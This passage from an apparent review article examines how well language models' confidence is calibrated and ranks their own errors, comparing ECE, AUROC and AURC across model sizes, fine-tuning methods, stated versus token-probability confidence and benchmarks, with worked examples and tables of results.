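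Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts the information about errors without erasing it. Their experiment cannot fully establish this because they tested only chat models, and the base models might have ranked their errors better. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of tuning more directly. They trained the same model in three ways on the same questions, drawn from the training sets of seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to produce the correct outputs, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) rewarded correct answers, and DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect or empty answers.

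| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2 | 0.806 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 3.4 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 13.5 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 11.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated the miscalibration, as expected from a loss that favours matching frequencies. However, it also trained the model on correct answers from the same benchmarks and on judging its own answers. The fine-tuned model's higher AUROC may therefore come partly from new knowledge, so it does not prove that the original chat model already contained this information.

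In *Know When You're Wrong*, GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, mainly because accuracy rose, although the abstract describes them as degrading confidence. The starting model had already had reinforcement learning, so much of the damage to calibration had probably happened before the experiment began. GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged, which is consistent with training distorting confidence values without losing the information that ranks errors.

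DPO did make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the yes-or-no reading questions, AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.761, and accuracy was nearly flat, between 92% and 96%, across the eight most confident groups. On grade-school mathematics, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The rejected reply in each mathematics training pair was an empty string, which teaches a model to prefer any answer to none but teaches it little about telling right answers from wrong ones. Anyone relying on a chat model's ranking should therefore measure its AUROC, even if the base model ranked errors well.

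## Confidence that models state in words

People who use a chat model through a text interface often cannot see its token probabilities, so the only measure of confidence they have is the figure the model writes in its answer. These figures change little with model size, and for most models they average between 80% and 100%. Larger models get more answers right, so their accuracy moves closer to their stated confidence and ECE falls, even if that confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

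### Getting a model to state a figure

The simplest method is to ask the model for its answer and its confidence together. Shen asked for an option letter, a comma and a whole number for the confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models reason briefly first. On multiple-choice questions, the models then gave a probability for every option.

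*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questioning with two alternatives and a combination of them. In self-reflection, a second prompt asks the model how confident it is in the answer it has just given. In top-*k* elicitation, the model lists three candidate answers with a probability for each, and the evaluator keeps the most probable one. On short factual questions, the alternatives gave lower ECE than direct questioning, but accuracy and AURC hardly changed, so the alternatives mostly raised or lowered the stated confidence without improving how it ranked the answers.

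Very small models sometimes fail to state a usable confidence. Llama 3.2 1B followed Shen's format in only 27.7% of its replies, although more lenient parsing recovered a confidence from 71.6%. Models also round their figures. In tests by Michael and colleagues on predicting lifespans, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. Rounding creates ties, which can weaken the ranking of answers by confidence.

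### Why ECE can fall without better self-knowledge

Write $\bar{c}$ for a model's mean confidence and acc for its overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = |\bar{c} - \text{acc}|$$

The inequality holds because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the second sum but not in the first. The final step holds because averaging the bins' confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size, gives the overall mean confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, nothing cancels and its ECE is exactly $\bar{c} - \text{acc}$.

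In the ten-answer example, models A and B both had 90% confidence in every answer, so ECE fell from 0.30 to zero as accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, while AUROC stayed at 0.5. If a larger model also stated 90% every time but was right 97% of the time, it would be underconfident, and ECE would rise to 0.07.

### Eleven models from 0.5B to 14B

Shen found almost exactly this pattern in August 2026. Shen tested eleven chat models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,271 questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options before testing, because the right option always came first in the starting version and a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%.

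Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. The table shows the Qwen2.5 results.

| Model | ARC accuracy (%) | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7 | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5 | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9 | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0 | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
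| 7B | 87.9 | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2 | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8 | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5 | 0.129 | 0.629 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on ARC rose by 58 percentage points and ECE fell by 47. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by 56 points and ECE fell by 50. By the bound above, mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident throughout. The sum is between 83% and 98% in every row, and on both tests it is higher for the 14B model than for the 0.5B one. The larger models therefore do not seem to have lower ECE because they stated lower confidence. From 1.5B to 3B, ECE on ARC rose slightly although accuracy improved, probably because the 3B model stated higher confidence.

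AUROC did improve with size in this family, from about chance to 0.63–0.66. In the other two families, the three Llama models stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 on both tests, and the Gemma models improved with size on TruthfulQA but not on ARC. The gain may depend on the prompt. Shen reran three models on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt, and their AUROCs were all between 0.54 and 0.58. With the original wording, they had ranged from 0.489 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.629 for Qwen2.5 14B.

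Gemma 3 12B is the clearest case of good calibration without good error ranking. On ARC, it answered 89.2% of questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC of 0.509 was indistinguishable from chance, given the 137 wrong answers in the test. If it had stated 95% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been 0.058 and its AUROC 0.5. On TruthfulQA, its ECE was much worse, at 0.262, but its AUROC was better, at 0.640, so its confidence was more useful there for telling right answers from wrong ones.

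Shen also looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20%. For each threshold, Shen used 200 labelled questions to calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the answers kept, with 95% certainty after allowing for the number of thresholds tried. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had a threshold with an upper bound below 20%. Two were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on ARC, where the thresholds kept 93.3% and 99.8% of answers. Both models' overall error rates were already well under 20%, so little filtering was needed. The third was Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, where keeping 43.6% of the answers reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%. No combination met a target of 10%.

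### Why temperature scaling can fail

Temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that is right less than half the time but always states more than 50% confidence. Dividing by a temperature cannot change the sign of a logit, so every rescaled confidence $\hat{c}$ stays above 0.5. Combined with the bound on ECE, this gives

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{c}_i - \text{acc} \;>\; 0.5 - \text{acc}$$

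Gemma 3 1B has an accuracy of 25.5% on ARC, and no temperature can bring its ECE there below 0.245. Shen reduced it from 0.687 to 0.262. The search stopped at a temperature of 100, which turns a stated confidence of 0.95 into 0.507.

Eight of the 22 combinations reached that maximum temperature. By the reported figures, five of the eight are within one percentage point of the limit and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it, although Shen describes all eight as within one point.

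Platt scaling can repair these models because it adds a constant to the logit, which can carry a confidence across 0.5. If stated confidence contains no information about errors, the best fit has a slope near zero and a constant equal to the logit of the accuracy. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, that constant is

$$b = \ln\frac{0.255}{0.745} \approx -1.07$$

and every answer gets a confidence of about 0.255. Shen's fitted Platt scaling reduced this model's ECE to 0.030 and left its AUROC at 0.516. The model is now well calibrated, but its confidence is little more than its overall accuracy attached to every answer.

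As with token probabilities, the right correction varies by task. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC, almost no change, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

### Larger models on harder questions

Larger models can be just as overconfident as smaller ones when the questions are hard enough. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues compared twelve models, including Phi-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy and the reliability of confidence generally improved with size, but ECE depended heavily on the test. It ranged from 2.6% to 14.2% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and from 49.0% to 84.2% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts.

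The table shows some of the SimpleQA results. If a model's confidence is uninformative, its AURC equals its error rate, so the difference between the last two columns shows how much ranking answers by confidence helps.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Error rate | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 8.5 | 84.1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9 | 84.2 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9 | 82.6 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
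| Mistral Medium | 20.2 | 68.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7 | 64.2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 12.0 | 58.5 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6 | 49.0 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9 | 52.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The three Mistral models follow the same pattern as the small Qwen models. As accuracy rises from 10.9% to 28.7%, ECE falls from 82.6% to 64.2%, and their sum stays around 90%. For the three least accurate models, AURC is almost the same as the error rate, so discarding their least confident answers barely lowers the error rate of the rest. GPT OSS 120B is barely more accurate than Mistral Small, but its confidence is much more informative.

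Wu and colleagues also measured what the figures are worth to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. A person with threshold *t* accepts an answer if its stated confidence *s* is at least *t*. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), so accepting pays on average exactly when the true chance of being right exceeds *t*. Declining an answer scores zero. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, a right answer earns *s* and a wrong one earns

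$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −1.4, and one given with 99% confidence scores −3.6. On SimpleQA, all twelve models had negative average scores, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini, so a person who trusted their stated confidence would have done worse than one who rejected every answer.

Recalibration removed this loss but produced almost no gain. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of Llama 3.3 70B from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised its average score from −2.97 to 0.024. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, and stating 19.4% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.020. The difference is smaller than the margin of error. Recalibration needed little data. For GPT OSS 120B, 50 labelled answers cut ECE from 64% to about 6%, and 1,000 lowered it only slightly more.

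### Hard questions and easy questions

Question difficulty affects calibration much as model ability does. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported that eleven models, tested on six sets of questions, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on the hard sets but underconfident on the easy ones, as psychologists have long observed in people.

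Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. Average stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

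Confidence therefore rose by 46 points while the probability of being right rose by 82. A straight line through these two averages is

$$\text{confidence} \approx 0.29 + 0.56 \times \text{accuracy}$$

On this line, models are overconfident when accuracy is below about 66% and underconfident when it is above. A larger model answers more of the same questions correctly, so increasing model size can move models from overconfidence through good calibration to underconfidence.

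The two Llama 3.1 models illustrate how little stated confidence responds to either difficulty or size. All figures are percentages.

| Test | 8B accuracy | 8B stated | 70B accuracy | 70B stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 33.7 | 88.8 | 38.4 | 89.5 |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 69.3 | 86.0 | 78.6 | 90.6 |
| Reading (SAT) | 83.8 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 85.8 |
| Science (SciQ) | 91.1 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

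The 8B model was more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, although it got only 34% of the puzzles right. On the reading questions, both models stated about 86% confidence, which made the 8B model slightly overconfident and the 70B model underconfident. Underconfidence can give a more capable model a higher ECE than a weaker one. On the science questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 98.1% of the time but stated only 82.7% confidence. Its ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B.

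### Models that reason before answering

The stated confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, follows the actual probability more closely. On LifeEval, the correlation between the two averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for six ordinary chat models. Some of the difference may come from memorised life tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in at least half of the answers from three of the reasoning models. But it found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, which still had a lower ECE (0.040) than any of the chat models.

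*SELFDOUBT* provides the best evidence here that stated confidence can improve at ranking as models grow. Its combined score adds stated confidence to a measure of doubt in the written reasoning, after putting the two on a common scale. The measure of doubt is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{\text{number of hedging phrases}}{\text{number of checking phrases} + 1}$$

where "maybe" is a hedge and "let me check" is a check. Averaging the separate results over the paper's three tests of science, general reasoning and professional knowledge shows where the combined score's rise in AUROC came from.

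| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, hedging and checking | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Nearly all of the trend comes from stated confidence, while the measure of doubt worked about equally well at every model size. For the 4B model, the wording of the reasoning predicted errors better than stated confidence did, and adding stated confidence made the score slightly worse.

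These AUROCs are also well above those that Shen measured for chat models of similar size. One possible reason is that Shen prompted the models to give an answer letter and a confidence figure immediately, while these models wrote out their reasoning first. The tests and models also differ, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Not every reasoning model does well. The stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, had an average AUROC of only 0.59, below that of Qwen3 4B.

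### Frontier models in late 2026

The broadest current comparison of stated confidence comes from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. In late November 2026, its leaderboard listed a calibration error for 53 of 55 entries. This is a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight than ECE to bins with large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is at least as high as ECE over the same bins.

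Across the leaderboard, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as one would expect if average confidence had stayed about the same. The 22 entries with accuracy below 10% averaged 6% accuracy and 80% calibration error. The 11 entries with accuracy above 30% and a calibration figure averaged 41% accuracy and 45% calibration error.

Individual models depart from this pattern. The most accurate entry scored 54.8% and had a calibration error of 39%. The second scored 46.5% with an error of 20%, while the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 46.4% with an error of 51%. GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% accuracy and an error of 38%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 36.2% and 47%. Differences in training can therefore matter as much for calibration as a large difference in accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported much lower calibration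 errors for those two reasoning models than for their predecessors.

Among the leading models on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, calibration has improved more slowly than accuracy. In August 2025, the top model had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. By November 2026, the top model's accuracy was more than twice as high, but its calibration error was only 11 percentage points lower.

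The test probably exaggerates the overconfidence of older models. Its organisers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models of the time failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. If it answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong, it will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on a test made from those 20. The organisers did not use newer models to select questions, so this effect should be weaker for those models, and part of the apparent improvement in calibration may come from the selection method.

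## Whether larger models rank their errors better or are only more accurate

AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, often rises with model size, but usually modestly and not in every model family. This partly supports the common claim in reviews of language model research that larger models are better at this. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) makes the claim, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports a consistent association with size. But the survey warns that the evidence covers few models, either below 9 billion parameters or proprietary and of undisclosed size, on tasks that differ from study to study. Some of the measures used to support the claim also improve when only accuracy rises.

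### Two calibrated models

Suppose a weaker model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.5 and the rest 0.9, while a stronger model gives a fifth of its answers 0.9 and the rest 0.99. Both are perfectly calibrated, so out of 1,000 answers each:

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Weaker | 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Stronger | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
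| Stronger | 0.99 | 800 | 792 | 8 |

The weaker model's accuracy is 70% and the stronger model's is 97.2%. A right answer outranks a wrong one if it is in the upper group and the wrong one is in the lower group, and two answers in the same group tie. For the weaker model, 450/700 = 0.643 of the right answers are in the upper group and 250/300 = 0.833 of the wrong ones are in the lower group, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.643 \times 0.833 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.643 \times 0.167 + 0.357 \times 0.833) = 0.74$$

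For the stronger model, the corresponding shares are 792/972 = 0.815 and 20/28 = 0.714, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.815 \times 0.714 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.815 \times 0.286 + 0.185 \times 0.714) = 0.76$$

The stronger model makes less than a tenth as many errors, but its confidence is hardly any better at picking them out.

There is a general formula for calibrated models. Take two random answers with confidences *c* and *c′*, where *c* is higher. The chance that only the first is right is *c*(1 − *c′*), and the chance that only the second is right is *c′*(1 − *c*). The difference between these is *c* − *c′*. Averaging over all pairs, and dividing by the chance 2*a*(1 − *a*) that exactly one of two answers is right, gives

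$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4a(1-a)}$$

where *a* is accuracy and *D* is the average difference in confidence between two random answers. *D* is 0.2 for the weaker model and 0.029 for the stronger one, about a seventh as much. But *a*(1 − *a*) also falls, to about an eighth, so AUROC barely changes.

AUROC therefore depends on how widely confidence is spread relative to how much outcomes vary. A third calibrated model that gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the rest 0.99 is right 97% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.67, lower than the weaker model's.

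### How accuracy lowers AURC

AURC makes the stronger model look far better because it averages error rates. The weaker model's error rate is 10% on the half of its answers with the highest confidence and rises to 30% on all of them. The stronger model's error rate never exceeds 2.8%.

| | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.972 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| AURC | 0.161 | 0.012 |
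| Excess AURC | 0.111 | 0.012 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Excess AURC also falls by about 90%, but it still depends partly on accuracy. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several papers that show this dependence.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* therefore divides excess AURC by the value that uninformative confidence would give. With overall error rate *r* and best attainable value AURC\*,

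$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{r - \text{AURC}^*}$$

which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for confidence that carries no information. By this measure the two models are nearly equal, in agreement with AUROC.

### Each model has its own errors to detect

Testing two models on the same questions does not make their AUROCs fully comparable. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that each model gets different questions wrong, so detecting errors is a different problem for each model.

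Suppose a small model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right with a confidence of 0.9, 30 wrong on obscure facts with a confidence of 0.3, and 10 wrong on trick questions with a confidence of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.875. A larger model has learned the 30 obscure facts and gives those answers a confidence of 0.9, but otherwise responds identically. Its only errors are the 10 trick questions, and all its answers have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC fell because the larger model stopped making the errors that were easy to detect, even though it is no worse at judging any question. If it had learned the answers to the trick questions instead, its AUROC would have risen to 1.

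Higher accuracy can also raise AUROC. Suppose a model chooses between two options using a single noisy piece of evidence, whose sign determines the answer and whose strength determines the confidence. Signal detection theory measures the quality of this evidence by *d′*, the distance between the average evidence for the two options in standard deviations of the noise. At *d′* = 1, accuracy is 69% and AUROC is 0.66. At *d′* = 2, accuracy is 84% and AUROC is 0.80. The model uses its evidence perfectly in both cases, so AUROC rises only because the evidence is better. This may explain part of the strong correlation between accuracy and AUROC among the 14 chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested.

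*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends correcting for the effect of accuracy where possible. The correction divides meta-*d′*, the *d′* that would explain how well confidence ranks the answers, by the *d′* that explains the accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all of the evidence behind the answers. However, researchers have recently challenged the assumption that the ratio is independent of accuracy. The method also requires a choice between two options, so it does not suit free-form answers.

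Researchers disagree about which measure to use when models differ in accuracy. Galil and colleagues prefer AUROC because an improvement in AURC may come from accuracy alone. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) favors AURC because it reflects the error rates a user would get. AURC is better for choosing a model to deploy, but it cannot show whether larger models rank their errors better. The conflict largely disappears when models are equally accurate. The 2019 paper proves that, in this case, one model is at least as good as another at every point on the ROC curve if and only if it is at least as good at every point on the risk-coverage curve.

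### Self-evaluation in 2022

Much of the early evidence that error ranking improves with size comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested their base models of 0.8B to 52B parameters. For P(True), in which a model judges whether its own answer is true, they sampled the answers at a temperature of 1. Also showing the model five of its own samples for the same question helped considerably on short answers but less on code and mathematics. Worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration, not AUROC.

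P(True) became better at identifying correct answers as model size increased in almost all cases. The most informative test had models of one size judge answers from models of another. Larger models were always better judges, and smaller models' answers were always easier to judge. Because different judges were compared on the same answers, differences in the errors being judged can't explain the larger models' advantage. Larger models also judged their own answers better than smaller models judged theirs, even though larger models' answers are harder to judge. But this advantage may come from knowing more, since a model that knows the right answer can easily reject a wrong one.

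To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and labelled each as right or wrong. The model and its extra output head learned to predict these labels from the question alone, so P(IK) ranks questions rather than particular answers.

When models were trained only on trivia, their AUROC generally increased with size on three other tasks: arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing word in a passage. The table gives the results for the 52B model, including those on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Neither the trivia-only training nor the broader training, which used trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, included GSM8k.

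| Test | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broader training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Even at 52B parameters, error ranking on unfamiliar tasks ranged from excellent to slightly better than chance. Broader training raised AUROC on LAMBADA by 0.25, so training data can greatly affect ranking at a fixed model size.

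Kadavath and colleagues warn against using Brier scores, where lower is better, to compare model sizes on difficult tasks. On code, the score for P(True) did not improve with size, because nearly every program from the small models was wrong and they could score well by always giving a probability near zero. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy *a*, its Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*). A model that is right 2% of the time would score about 0.02, and one that is right half the time would score 0.25, although neither can rank its answers.

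P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is in general rather than whether a particular model can answer it. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12B models with different pretraining data and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model could answer, but the differences were only about six percentage points. Such questions are probably borderline for both models, so the test may understate how much P(IK) depends on the model.

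Not every signal improved with size. Kadavath and colleagues also measured how varied a model's sampled answers were, expecting more variety when the model did not know the answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the AUROC of this measure fell as models grew, because larger models could write many different correct programs.

### Decision models in October 2026

*Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) reports a more recent comparison with far more data. Yan and Guo fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of 0.8B, 2B and 4B parameters on 13 million Chinese-language decisions, such as true/false judgements, multiple-choice questions and ratings. They tested the models on about 305,000 questions with a single correct answer, using the maximum softmax probability as confidence. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

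| | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 83.11 | 84.11 | 85.97 |
| ECE (%) | 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| AURC (%) | 3.40 | 3.08 | 2.52 |
| Excess AURC (%) | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.48 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.114 |

The larger models are more accurate and also rank their errors better, as Yan and Guo conclude from the excess AURC, but this metric exaggerates the improvement in ranking. Excess AURC fell by 22% from the smallest model to the largest, while normalised AURC fell by only 7%. If normalised AURC had stayed at 0.123, higher accuracy alone would have lowered excess AURC to about 1.60%, a reduction roughly 70% as large as the one observed.

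The 4B model ranked its errors best despite having the highest ECE, though the ECE trend is partly an artefact of pooling the questions. The 0.8B model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and the two cancelled out in the pooled ECE. Within medicine, law and finance, the 4B model had a lower ECE than the 0.8B model.

Ranking varied by subject too. Normalised AURC, again calculated from the reported figures, was:

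| Subject | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Medicine | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| Law | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Finance | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

From 0.8B to 2B, ranking improved only on general questions. From 2B to 4B, it improved in all four subjects, most clearly in law and finance, where accuracy also rose most. The comparison between 2B and 4B is the better test of size, because Yan and Guo trained those two models with the same objective but the 0.8B model with a simpler one. But they trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

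The models rank their errors partly by telling question types apart. The 0.8B model got 95% of true/false questions right, 78% of multiple-choice questions and 56% of ratings. If it gave every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of question, its AUROC would be 0.73. The same calculation for the 4B model gives 0.72, so question type does not explain the improvement with size. But a model can get a respectable AUROC on a mixed test without being able to find its errors among similar questions.

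The paired results also confirm that larger models get some questions wrong that smaller models answer correctly. Moving from 2B to 4B corrected 14,317 answers but introduced 8,640 new errors, which made up about a fifth of the 4B model's errors.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activations may contain information about errors that its output does not. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a middle layer's activations whether the model's answer would be correct. They expected this to work better in larger models and tested it on Qwen2.5 chat models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters.

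AUROC stayed about the same with model size on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, and rose on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Bhatnagar and colleagues also report AURAC, the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are progressively dropped. AURAC rose on both datasets, including by 12.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro from the 7B to the 32B model. Bhatnagar and colleagues take both trends as confirmation that larger models give stronger signals and better-calibrated confidence.

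Larger models clearly ranked their errors better on only one of the two datasets, MMLU-Pro, as measured by AUROC. AURAC is essentially one minus AURC, so it rises with accuracy even if ranking stays the same, which is probably what happened on WebQuestions. Neither AUROC nor AURAC measures calibration.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compares an internal signal with stated confidence in 2B and 7B models that answer questions about images. Both models were highly accurate, so differences in accuracy affect the comparison less than usual. The 7B model's internal signal had an AUROC near 1 under almost all kinds of image damage, and the gap between this signal and stated confidence was larger than in the 2B model. Stated confidence stayed around chance, as it did for Shen's Llama models. Whether ranking improves with size can therefore depend on which signal is used.

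### More accurate models with worse ranking

Models of similar size can differ substantially in AUROC. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions, using average token log probability as confidence. The last column shows accuracy on the most confident half of answers, where Cacioli reports it.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Confident half right (%) |
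|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8 | 0.847 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 56.0 | 0.792 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4 | 0.833 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 62.7 | 0.760 | 80.1 |

The base Llama model was the least accurate but had the highest AUROC, while the most accurate model had the lowest. Ranking made a practical difference for Llama 3 chat, which was less accurate than Gemma 2 overall but more accurate on the half of its answers it was most confident in. The base Llama model was still less accurate than both on its most confident half, because its overall accuracy was much lower.

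Four models are too few to establish that accuracy and ranking are inversely related, and Cacioli found no relation on a second set of questions. Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relation on the trivia questions, largely because an automatic marker often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, especially Mistral's. Correcting the marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 percentage points and lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Marking errors can therefore create or hide a trend across models, especially if some models write longer answers.

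Commercial models show no steady trend either. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5 nano, but GPT-4.1 nano (0.87) did better than the larger GPT-4.1 mini (0.79). Each model answered only 108 questions, so these figures are imprecise. GPT-5.5 has no AUROC because it answered every question correctly and so had no errors to rank.

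### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would compare sizes within one model family, with the same training data and method and several training runs per size. *SELFDOUBT*, however, reports a rise in AUROC from 4B to 120B between models from different developers. The test would also use the same confidence signal, prompt and marking method throughout, and report results separately for each type of question.

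Holding accuracy fixed is harder. One way is to stop training the larger model once it is as accurate as the smaller one. Giving the larger model harder questions would also equalise accuracy, but any difference in ranking might then come from the difference in questions.

Another approach is to compare the models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, so that they have the same errors to detect. Yan and Guo's 2B and 4B models have the same outcome on about 92% of the questions, including some 34,000 that both get wrong. Yan and Guo stored the probabilities for every question, so they could make this comparison without rerunning the models. It would leave out the questions where size changed the outcome, but a higher AUROC for the 4B model on the rest could not be due to easier errors.

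The test also needs enough right and wrong answers from every model. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small models answered 200 trivia questions and got only 12 and 5 right. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, wider than most of the reported differences between model sizes. Very accurate models make too few errors. A test that covers a wide range of sizes therefore needs thousands of questions of varied difficulty.

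## How informative the confidence of small supervisors is

The confidence of a language model with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters can help find its errors, but how much it helps depends mainly on how the confidence is obtained. The confidence figures that such a model writes out are almost useless for this. Token probabilities are more informative, particularly after the model has been given a few worked examples or fine-tuned on true labels. A separate predictor that uses the model's internal activations does better still, although its best published results are probably inflated.

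### Wrong level or missing information

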